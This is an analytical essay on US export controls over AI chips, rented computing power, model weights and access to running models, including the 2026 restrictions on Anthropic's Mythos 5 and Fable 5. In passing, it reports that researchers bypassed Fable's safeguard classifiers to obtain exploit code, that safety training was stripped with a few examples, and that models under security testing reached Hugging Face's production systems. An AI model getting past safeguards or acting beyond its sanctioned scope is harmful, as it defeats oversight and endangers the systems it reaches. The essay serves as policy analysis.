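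The Remote Access Security Act would instead add remote access to the activities that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may control under the Export Control Reform Act. It would not require any licences until BIS wrote a rule. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the bill in 2025, telling colleagues that China could use the cloud to get around controls on physical exports. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate has its own version, S. 3519, but does not appear to have voted on either text. An Associated Press account of the bill's progress on 16 November mentioned only the House vote.

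The two versions differ over which cloud services they cover. The Senate bill borrows its terms from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American standards agency, which divides cloud services into three types:

- Infrastructure as a service is the rental of basic computing resources, on which the customer installs and runs its own programs.
- Platform as a service adds tools that the provider maintains, so a customer can upload data and a training program without managing the machines.
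- Software as a service is a finished program that the customer uses over the internet, such as an email service or a chatbot.

S. 3519 covers only infrastructure. IAPS objects that a company barred from renting bare machines could train the same model on a managed platform, and wants the Senate to add platforms, including any service for training or running AI models. This seems right, since both services can use the same chips and produce the same weights. The broader House text appears to cover finished software too, including access to American AI models. IAPS warns that a broad law could give the executive sweeping power over ordinary software, but says it might help if Congress stated clearly what BIS may and may not do about models.

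The Senate version also covers fewer customers. It applies only to governments, companies and people connected with China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and only to their access to items on the control list. IAPS would keep the limit to listed items, because removing it would bring in EAR99 items, which include a great deal of everyday software.

### How the November 2026 rule works

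BIS acted before the Senate did, releasing its rule on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect three days later. In its announcement, BIS attributed the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." A week before the release, the Treasury secretary had challenged the Commerce secretary over Megaspeed.

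The central provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, attaches a condition to the chips rather than declaring cloud computing to be an export. Shipping chips to a data centre has always been an export, and the EAR also regulate a "transfer (in-country)", which includes a change in an item's use or user within one foreign country. The new end-use control covers all of these steps for data centres with tenants from China, Macau or the other Group D:5 countries, if the person taking the step knows the tenants will receive more than a set amount of computing power.

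Suppose a Norwegian operator bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 to serve universities, and in March 2027 wants to lease 1,000 of them to the German branch of Alibaba. The chips stay in their racks, and nobody in China touches them. The operator still needs a licence, for three reasons:

1. The lease changes what the chips are for. BIS places the duty on the owner or operator of the data centre, or on whoever else makes the transfer, and it applies even to a party that had no role in the original export.
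2. The headquarters test applies to tenants as it does to buyers of chips, so Alibaba's German branch counts as Chinese. Volvo Cars, a Swedish company with a Chinese majority owner, would presumably count as well.
3. A thousand H100s exceed the threshold, which is an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000.

The operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the lease over several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning networked sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. The word "aggregate" also suggests that BIS would combine the chips of two unrelated Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each. The firm lists the counting method as a key issue for companies to raise before comments close on 19 January 2027.

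The section covers AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American parts does not apply, so an operator can't avoid the rule by buying a foreign-made server in which a covered American chip accounts for little of the value.

Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, so the control's effect depends largely on decisions it has yet to make, and the administration can tighten or relax the control without rewriting it. The announcement came on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

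The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user. BIS justifies this by saying that they do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models. The exemption also spares companies such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok, from having to seek a licence for much of their ordinary business.

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the tenants will be, and the Commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The exemption for American-owned buyers, which Stan says depends on monthly reports, covers only this requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a licence under section 744.24 to rent 1,000 H100s to Alibaba.

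The new list of countries replaces a much broader plan. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that one of these, the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers, remained in force. The November rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule and restores the earlier licence requirements for several dozen countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

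A company that can no longer rent Nvidia chips might design its own and have them made abroad. The tighter rules for overseas chipmakers restrict this option, and they also apply to packaging firms. How much they restrict a designer depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

### What a cluster at the threshold can do

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold works out as

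12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

An operator can therefore rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese customers without a licence under section 744.24. The limit for Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, is roughly 330 chips.

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. In a real training run it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and 40 per cent of the theoretical speed is a reasonable result. At that rate, 760 H100s perform

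760 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations a second

They would need about 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or ten and a half years, to perform 10^26 operations. Training with 8-bit numbers could at best halve that time. The limit is therefore strict for training runs of this size, since a developer that wanted to finish one within three months would need more than 30,000 H100s, about 40 times the threshold.

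But developers have made strong models with much less. DeepSeek reported that the full training of V3 took 2.788 million H800 hours. At the same speed per chip, 760 H100s could repeat the run in about five months. DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1, a model trained to reason through problems before answering, and reported that this took 512 H800s less than two weeks. Those 512 chips have a combined TPP of about 8.1 million, two thirds of the threshold. These figures leave out failed experiments, which can take more computing power than the final run. They still show that a tenant below the threshold could add important abilities to an existing model, including one whose weights it had downloaded for free.

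A cluster of this size can also run very large models. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 760 of them hold about 61 terabytes. That is enough for 21 copies of Moonshot's 2.8-terabyte Kimi K3, or somewhat fewer in practice because each copy also needs working memory. Each copy can handle many requests at once, so the cluster would have ample capacity for a hacking group running AI agents against hundreds of targets, or for a police agency searching intercepted messages.

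BIS lists both training and running advanced models among its concerns, and mentions cyber-espionage and disinformation as well as weapons design. The threshold is better suited to controlling training than to controlling how models are run. A much lower threshold would cover more of these uses, but it would also require small companies and university laboratories to get licences even though their work poses little risk.

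### What a provider can know about its customers

An operator knows how many chips each tenant rents, because it bills for them, but it is much less likely to know who ultimately controls the tenant. BIS expects data centres to carry out "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership by people in the D:5 countries or Macau. That takes a few minutes for a large company such as Alibaba. It could take weeks for a new Singapore-registered company with a parent in the Cayman Islands and a director who holds the shares for somebody else, and the result could still be uncertain.

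Renting 760 H100s at $2 an hour each would cost about $13 million a year. A tenant with that budget can easily afford a shell company to hide its identity, and the operator can afford an investigator. But the operator also has a reason not to look too closely, since it might lose the contract. The broad legal meaning of "knowledge" weakens that incentive. An operator that makes proper enquiries and is deceived has a good defence, though the tenant will already have used the chips by then.

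Several resellers may stand between a data center's operator and the developer using its servers. A Malaysian operator may lease a hall to a Thai company, which rents servers to a Singaporean one, which sells computing time to a developer in Beijing. The rule covers indirect access, so the operator can't rely on the Thai company's identity alone. But only the last reseller deals with the developer, and the other companies can each truthfully report that their own customer is not Chinese.

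A company can also move its headquarters. If a Chinese start-up's founders set up a parent company in Singapore and run the business from there, its rental of computing power may fall outside the licence requirement even though the same engineers do the same work. BIS's instruction to examine "control" as well as ownership gives operators reason to be suspicious of such a customer, but no clear rule for when to refuse one.

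A tenant could also rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. No operator would exceed the threshold, and since the rule counts by data centre or linked group, none would necessarily know about the other nine. This works better for running a model than for training one. Requests to a finished model are independent, so ten separate clusters can answer them as well as one large one. In ordinary training, the chips must constantly exchange updates to the model, and connections between distant sites are far slower than those inside a building. Developers have methods for training with less communication, but these add complexity and can waste computing power. A tenant that joined the ten sites into one system might also turn them into "linked data centers" without their operators realising.

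A threshold based on the number of chips protects privacy because the operator can apply it without reading anything a tenant stores or runs. The exemption for recommender systems partly undoes this protection. A company like ByteDance can train a recommender and a language model on the same kind of chip, and electricity use does not reliably show which one is running. The operator must either accept the tenant's word or inspect the work. Inspection would expose trade secrets and perhaps personal data, and it may be impossible, because the H100 has a mode that encrypts a tenant's data so that even the machine's owner cannot read it.

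Washington intends to rely on foreign governments as well as operators. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, stricter chip licensing and lower standing in the American export control system. Foreign governments can require company owners to identify themselves and can inspect buildings, so they are better able than most operators to find a hidden tenant.

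### Whether BIS has the authority

Commerce based the rule on ECRA, as Johnson notes, and put it into force without first inviting public comment. ECRA exempts export controls from the usual duty to consult the public and from the usual procedure for challenging a regulation in court. An operator challenging the rule would probably have to show that BIS had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, not merely that it had been inconsistent.

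BIS has a good argument that it stayed within the statute. ECRA lets it control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, and end-use controls are not new. On this view, barring a chip from serving Chinese tenants is the same kind of condition as barring a machine tool from making missile parts. BIS calls the measure "a logical extension" of its existing controls.

Critics can reply that leasing a chip to a new customer changes neither its owner nor its use, because the operator still uses it to sell computing power. For years, BIS told companies that this sale was a service outside its rules. IAPS, writing before the November rule, concluded that the agency did not read its own powers as covering cloud services and that Congress needed to clarify them. Lawler's case for the House bill rested on the same premise. But a pending bill is weak evidence of what an existing law means,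 because Congress often legislates to confirm a power or remove doubt about it.

The argument for BIS is strongest for chips it has yet to license, because it can attach conditions to the export. It is weaker for chips that an operator bought lawfully years ago and rented out in reliance on the 2009 opinion. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legal status of such earlier arrangements "contestable". The rule also does not appear to reach chips that never left the United States. A Chinese company that rents servers in Virginia causes no export or foreign transfer of the hardware, so closing that part of the gap probably does require an act of Congress.

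An operator may never get to test these questions in court. If it ignores the February deadline, BIS can use its established powers to restrict the operator's next chip purchase, without having to prove authority over the old chips. A data centre that cannot buy new chips will soon struggle to keep its customers.

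## Model weights: thresholds, copying and open release

Training a model on thousands of rented chips produces one valuable file, the trained weights. Anyone else who gets a copy can skip the training and avoid most of the controls on chips and rented servers. The United States first put model weights on its export control list in January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office.

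The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) targets a model's weights because they are the hardest part for a rival to reproduce. The architecture and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. The agency feared, among other things, that advanced models would help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. It also concluded that storing weights in any foreign country, even an ally with strong export controls, raises the risk of theft.

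### The rise and fall of ECCN 4E091

The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, although an exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or 18 favoured countries, including Britain, Germany and Japan. The law firm alert *The Parting Blow*, by ArentFox Schiff, notes that the entry had its own foreign direct product rule, which extended American law to weights that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* also made it a red flag if a cloud provider's computing power would help certain foreign customers train a model above the threshold.

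BIS exempted open-weight models of any size because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since buyers could download the stronger model for free. This would have given foreign developers some influence over which American models were controlled. If Moonshot had published the weights of a model stronger than a closed American one, the American model's weights would have become exempt.

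Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration dropped enforcement two days earlier. Morrison Foerster reports that industry and American allies had protested, and that the administration promised a replacement without settling what it would contain. The unenforced entry stayed on the list for 22 months in all.

BIS does not appear to have replaced it with another general control on weights. Weights without their own entry on the control list would ordinarily count as EAR99, so an American developer could send a closed model to a data centre in Norway without a licence. End-use controls, the Entity List and is-informed letters still apply.

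Nobody enforced 4E091, so there is no record of how well it would have worked. It would probably have blocked few sales, because developers of leading closed models rarely sell the weights. It would have most affected the copies that developers send abroad for their own use. In the 2025 rule, BIS acknowledged that American companies may need to keep models in foreign data centres to serve customers there well, but it wanted them to do so only under strict security conditions.

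### How quickly a model can be copied

Developers often store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes a model cheaper to run at a small cost in accuracy. At that precision, the file size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 is

2.8 × 10^12 weights × 4 bits = 1.12 × 10^13 bits = 1.4 terabytes

A line that carries 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed in a data centre, moves the file in

1.12 × 10^13 ÷ 10^10 = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes

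Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so its owner may not notice. Smuggling chips of comparable value, by contrast, involves crates, false shipping papers and a buyer who can install them, and each chip that reaches China is missing from somewhere else.

Model weights given only to selected recipients have leaked even without espionage. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral leaked through an employee of one of its early customers. The intended recipients were legitimate in both cases, so a government could have licensed the transfers without preventing the leaks.

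Deliberate publication is just as hard to reverse. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot scheduled the full release of Kimi K3's weights for 27 July 2026. Even if a developer deletes its own download page, it can't delete other people's copies or the altered versions they have made. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a count of more than two million public models on the hosting site Hugging Face by 2025, many of them derived from other models.

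### Testing the 10^26 threshold

Regulators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate the number before training begins. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of weights the model uses for each fragment of text, and D is the number of fragments in the training data. Each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a fragment, and about four more when the developer's computers work out how to adjust it.

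DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments of text. Its training therefore took 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the American threshold. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, set off a fall in American technology shares in January 2025, two weeks after BIS published its rule.

The rule was based on the assumption that the best models would keep getting bigger. BIS observed that leading developers were multiplying their computing power and data every year and planned to continue. In early 2025, Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger, according to Mollick, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

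In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capability. If 4E091 had been in force, Anthropic could have exported the weights of most of its new models without a licence under that entry.

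*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the disclosed figure includes the later stages of training, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving those out. But one reply points out that "most" in the disclosure leaves room for the company's very strongest models to have used more. The threshold might therefore still have caught the few models that worried officials most, though it would have missed others that were ahead of nearly everything else available.

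On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone had left an incident at Hugging Face outside regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test with reduced safeguards found a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Anthropic had supported 10^26 as a starting point in SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. It expects the change to bring in more of its own models than of its competitors', because it believes it trains more efficiently.

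David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations would burden small developers and favour rich ones. He put leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times higher (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, since many leading models are evidently much closer to 10^25 than he said. The worry about small developers is still reasonable, because chips get cheaper and each year more companies can afford to cross any fixed threshold, including some whose models are far behind the frontier.

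Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. If that requirement halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2025 would take a quarter of that in 2027. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more harmless models while missing more dangerous ones. Lowering it catches more of the dangerous models but also more of the harmless ones.

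Removing a model's safeguards takes so little computing power that no plausible threshold would cover it, and the same is often true of distillation. Gomes makes a similar criticism of the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations and uses 10^23 as a rough guide to whether it counts as general-purpose. Someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards generally modifies it too little to become responsible for it under the Act.

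### Parameters, rankings and tests

Regulators could count a model's weights, also called its parameters, instead of the operations used to train it. Anyone with the model file can check the number of weights, but not the amount of training compute. However, the number of weights is a poor measure of ability. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights in total, compared with 405 billion for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, but Meta used more than ten times as much computing power to train Llama. A parameter limit would also give developers a reason to build smaller models and train them for longer.

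A rule based on a ranking adjusts automatically as models improve, because it compares them with one another. But it would always restrict the top few models, even if they were harmless, and would stop restricting a dangerous one once enough better models appeared. Developers can also tune a model to change its rank. In April 2025, the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in a popular leaderboard was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it published.

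Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a limit based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replied with figures that show the weakness of relying on loss alone. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference came from the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137 despite a worse loss, although comparisons on the index are rough because the test settings varied.

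Tests of dangerous abilities come closest to measuring what governments care about. They can also be quick. The British and American government AI institutes published an assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced the model and four days before the date set for releasing its weights. But it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. A better prompt, extra software tools or a little more training may bring out an ability the testers missed, and anyone can try these methods once the weights are public.

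| Basis for the threshold | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers can estimate it before training | Efficient training, distillation and small harmful changes |
| Number of parameters | Anyone with the file can check it | How long and how well the developer trained the model |
| Ranking | Adjusts as models improve | Whether the top models are dangerous, or lower ones safe |
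| Pretraining loss | Developers can measure it before the later stages | Abilities added by those stages |
| Tested capability | Measures the feared ability directly | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out |

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential Anthropic draft that would set the threshold for blocking a model at more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This threshold defines which harms count, but an official deciding whether to block a model would have to predict those harms from its performance on practice tasks.

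The measures work better in sequence. A low compute threshold could determine which developers must submit to testing, and the test results could determine which weights need a licence. A small developer with a harmless model would then pay for an evaluation but could export the model freely, which answers part of Sacks's objection. Anthropic's proposal, which is meant for pacing AI development rather than export control, also combines several measures, including a model's ability to escape monitoring.

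### Protecting weights from theft

An export rule protects weights only if their owner can prevent theft, because thieves bypass the licensing process. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research institute RAND, is the standard reference. It identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware before delivery, and sets out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should be able to stop.

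| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would take years and probably require government help. This matters for export controls because a rival state that could gain a military advantage from the weights might well give top priority to stealing them.

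Many of RAND's recommendations aim to reduce the number of copies of the weights, the machines that hold them and the people who have access. It is also useful to limit how fast data can leave those machines. The limit slows the theft of weights, which are large files, but still lets the model's answers through because they are mostly text and take up little space. At 10 megabits a second, a thousandth of the speed in the earlier example, Kimi K3 would take 13 days to copy instead of 19 minutes, which would give the security team more time to notice.

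Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. It designed them mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and said they did not cover the most sophisticated state operations. That would put them below SL4 on RAND's scale.

Insiders are difficult to stop because they need some access to do their jobs. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing hundreds of confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centres. They said the engineer had pasted the material into a notes application on a work laptop, converted it to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This method would not work for 1.4 terabytes of weights, but an engineer who knows how to train a good model can take that valuable knowledge elsewhere without copying the weights.

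### The argument over open release

Security measures no longer protect a model's weights once the developer publishes them. People who want governments to restrict open release point first to its permanence, which means that a mistake about a model's dangers cannot be corrected. The developer also loses control over the model's safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20, and a finding by the British AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples can do this in minutes.

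Developers also cannot monitor copies of an open model that others run on their own machines. If the Chinese hackers Anthropic detected in 2025 had used such a copy, no developer would have seen their activity. Rival armed forces can also obtain published weights. In 2024, researchers from Chinese military institutes described an intelligence tool they had built on an early Llama model, whose licence prohibited military use.

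Gomes replies that restriction misses the real weakness, because the attack using ten training examples also worked on a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune over the internet. Closed models are vulnerable too, but OpenAI can inspect the training examples, withdraw the service or repair the model for everyone. Meta can't do any of this for a copy of Llama on somebody else's computer.

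The stronger arguments for open release concern what people would lose without it. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally, and outsiders can check a developer's safety claims more thoroughly with them. Small companies can build products without paying a competitor for access. A hospital or a bank can have a model search its software for flaws without sending the code to anyone else, so open weights help defenders as well as attackers.

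Open weights also protect users from losing a supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski note that when Anthropic disabled two models worldwide in June 2026 after the Commerce Department's letter, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. No foreign government can switch off a model that runs on a company's own servers. Much of the world cannot train a substitute. Gomes cites a survey that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the kind of chips AI needs.

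Gomes also argues that restriction without a supervised alternative will push users towards smuggled chips, unofficial tools and providers in countries with weaker rules, where regulators see less. Some of his evidence is indirect, since people who smuggle chips to evade limits on them may not respond the same way to limits on models. But any government acting alone does face the basic problem. Chinese companies publish the strongest open models, so an American ban on open release would remove Kimi K3's American competitors while leaving Kimi K3 available to everybody.

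Much of the dispute is about marginal risk, which is the harm that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency used this test in 2024 and found too little evidence to justify restrictions, though it recommended that the government keep monitoring for such evidence. By the same test, releasing a model that only matches Kimi K3 adds little risk, but releasing the first public model that can reliably break into well-defended networks would add a great deal. In that case, delaying the release by a few months might be enough if software companies used the closed model in the meantime to find and fix the flaws it could exploit.

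### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried to control the spread of powerful software before. Until 1996 it treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies generally had to limit the encryption in exported products to 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough to try them all. In 1995 a French student broke one in eight days with about 120 workstations and two larger computers.

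The export controls did not stop encryption programs from spreading. Phil Zimmermann's encryption software PGP spread abroad over the internet in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. Supporters later printed the source code in books, which were legal to export, and volunteers overseas scanned the pages to rebuild the program. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption method, sued the government, and in 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that the licensing system violated the right to free speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed most of the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing.

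The policy also left a flaw in ordinary software that exposed Americans along with everybody else. In 2015, fifteen years after the restrictions had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

Opponents of weight controls see the same pattern: files cross borders freely, foreign suppliers fill the gap and domestic companies bear the cost. Parts of the comparison are sound, especially for models that are already public. The legal argument is less certain, because the court in Bernstein protected source code as a way for programmers to express ideas to one another, whereas model weights are numbers that no person wrote and nobody can read.

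Foreign programmers could also write encryption software themselves from published mathematics. A leading AI model is harder to reproduce because producing one takes a large cluster of chips and scarce expertise. A closed model may therefore have no foreign equivalent for months, and controlling its weights can matter during that time.

The other difference is the hardware a user needs. PGP ran on a home computer, while Kimi K3's weights alone fill the memory of 18 H100s, even at 4 bits per weight. Three standard eight-chip servers would hold the weights and leave some memory for running the model. Their chips alone would cost about $720,000, at $30,000 each. Controls on hardware can therefore still restrict the use of a model that everyone is free to download.

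They restrict large-scale use much more than occasional use. A user could rent those 24 H100s for $48 an hour, at $2 per chip. Smaller open models run on a single good laptop, and the encryption precedent applies to them almost fully.

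## Cutting off access to a running model

A closed model's weights stay on its developer's servers, so a government can cut off the model's users by ordering the developer to stop serving them, without tracking down any copies. The United States first used export controls this way on 12 June 2026, against two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier.

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking.

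### Eighteen days in June

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and on the evening of 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States.

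Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance.

The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a French engineer on a work visa in Boston. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone within hours.

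The two sides disagreed about how serious the weakness was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and imposed the control only after the company refused. Anthropic described the flaws the model had found as minor and already known, and said that recalling models over such a narrow weakness would essentially halt new releases across the industry (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

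Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. One of them was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, so Chinese intelligence officers did not need Fable for anything in Amazon's report.

That is good evidence that this weakness added little risk, although it comes from the company under restriction. It does not show that Fable was safe, because a broader bypass could have given the public Mythos's hacking ability. Nobody had found such a bypass, but Anthropic expected somebody eventually would. The government therefore had grounds to worry, but it has published little to explain why it had to act that evening. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

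After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to listed trusted partners and to both their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counted more than 100 American institutions on the list, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, and Fable remained restricted.

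Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that a third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the licence requirement for both models. The German broadcaster DW says that Anthropic had first agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and deal with security risks. By then Anthropic had also trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but refused harmless coding requests more often. Fable returned on 1 July.

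### Whether a model's answer is an export

When someone in Toronto sends Fable a question, a server runs the model and returns an answer, but the weights stay on the server. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". American export law was written for the transfer of technology, and it is unclear whether it also covers access.

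Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

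Both provisions can justify controlling an item, but neither makes answering a question an export. The government still has to show that Anthropic sends or releases a controlled item to the user.

That is easiest to show for Anthropic's own staff. Employees who work directly with the weights have the technology itself, so requiring a licence for foreign employees who do this work fits the deemed-export rule fairly well. Rozenshtein points out that the requirement could also shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

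The government's best argument about customers is that the model's answers to them may be controlled technology. The law defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Suppose the control list covers a certain program for breaking into networks, and Fable generates an explanation of how to build it for a foreign user. That explanation may be controlled technology, and Anthropic has clearly released it to the user. An engineer who emailed the same explanation abroad might need a licence, and it is hard to see why a company should be exempt because a model generated the text.

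But most of the models' answers have nothing to do with any controlled item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter required a licence for the models as a whole and did not identify the items that their answers might help someone build. To justify stopping all the answers, the government has to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones, which was the point the two sides disputed.

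The definition of "release" creates a further difficulty. When BIS revised the definition in 2016, it explained that a release must reveal the technology and that potential access is not enough. Fable's customers never see the model's weights, architecture or source code, and they have only potential access to answers it has not yet given.

Harvard Law Review bases another objection on the deemed-export rule, which excludes object code even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the mere possibility of extracting something from a model's answers should not count as a release. This objection applies only to users inside the country, since sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. The government's problem in the case of the user in Toronto is that Anthropic sends no program at all.

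BIS opinions from 2009 to 2014 classed remote software use as a service, which also weakens the government's case. They were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent the letter. This objection is stronger against the letter than against the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, because that rule regulates physical chips. The rule did not settle whether using a model is an export.

The order's second legal ground, Section 744.22, concerns particular countries, which is hard to reconcile with an order that also covered Canadians and Britons. The government could reply that people would have evaded a narrower ban, since Anthropic already restricted access by region and Chinese developers had allegedly got around this with thousands of false accounts. That is a reasonable argument about effectiveness, but it does not show that the regulation permits a worldwide ban.

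The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology for control. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the Commerce Department had done either and, if not, why it thought it could skip them.

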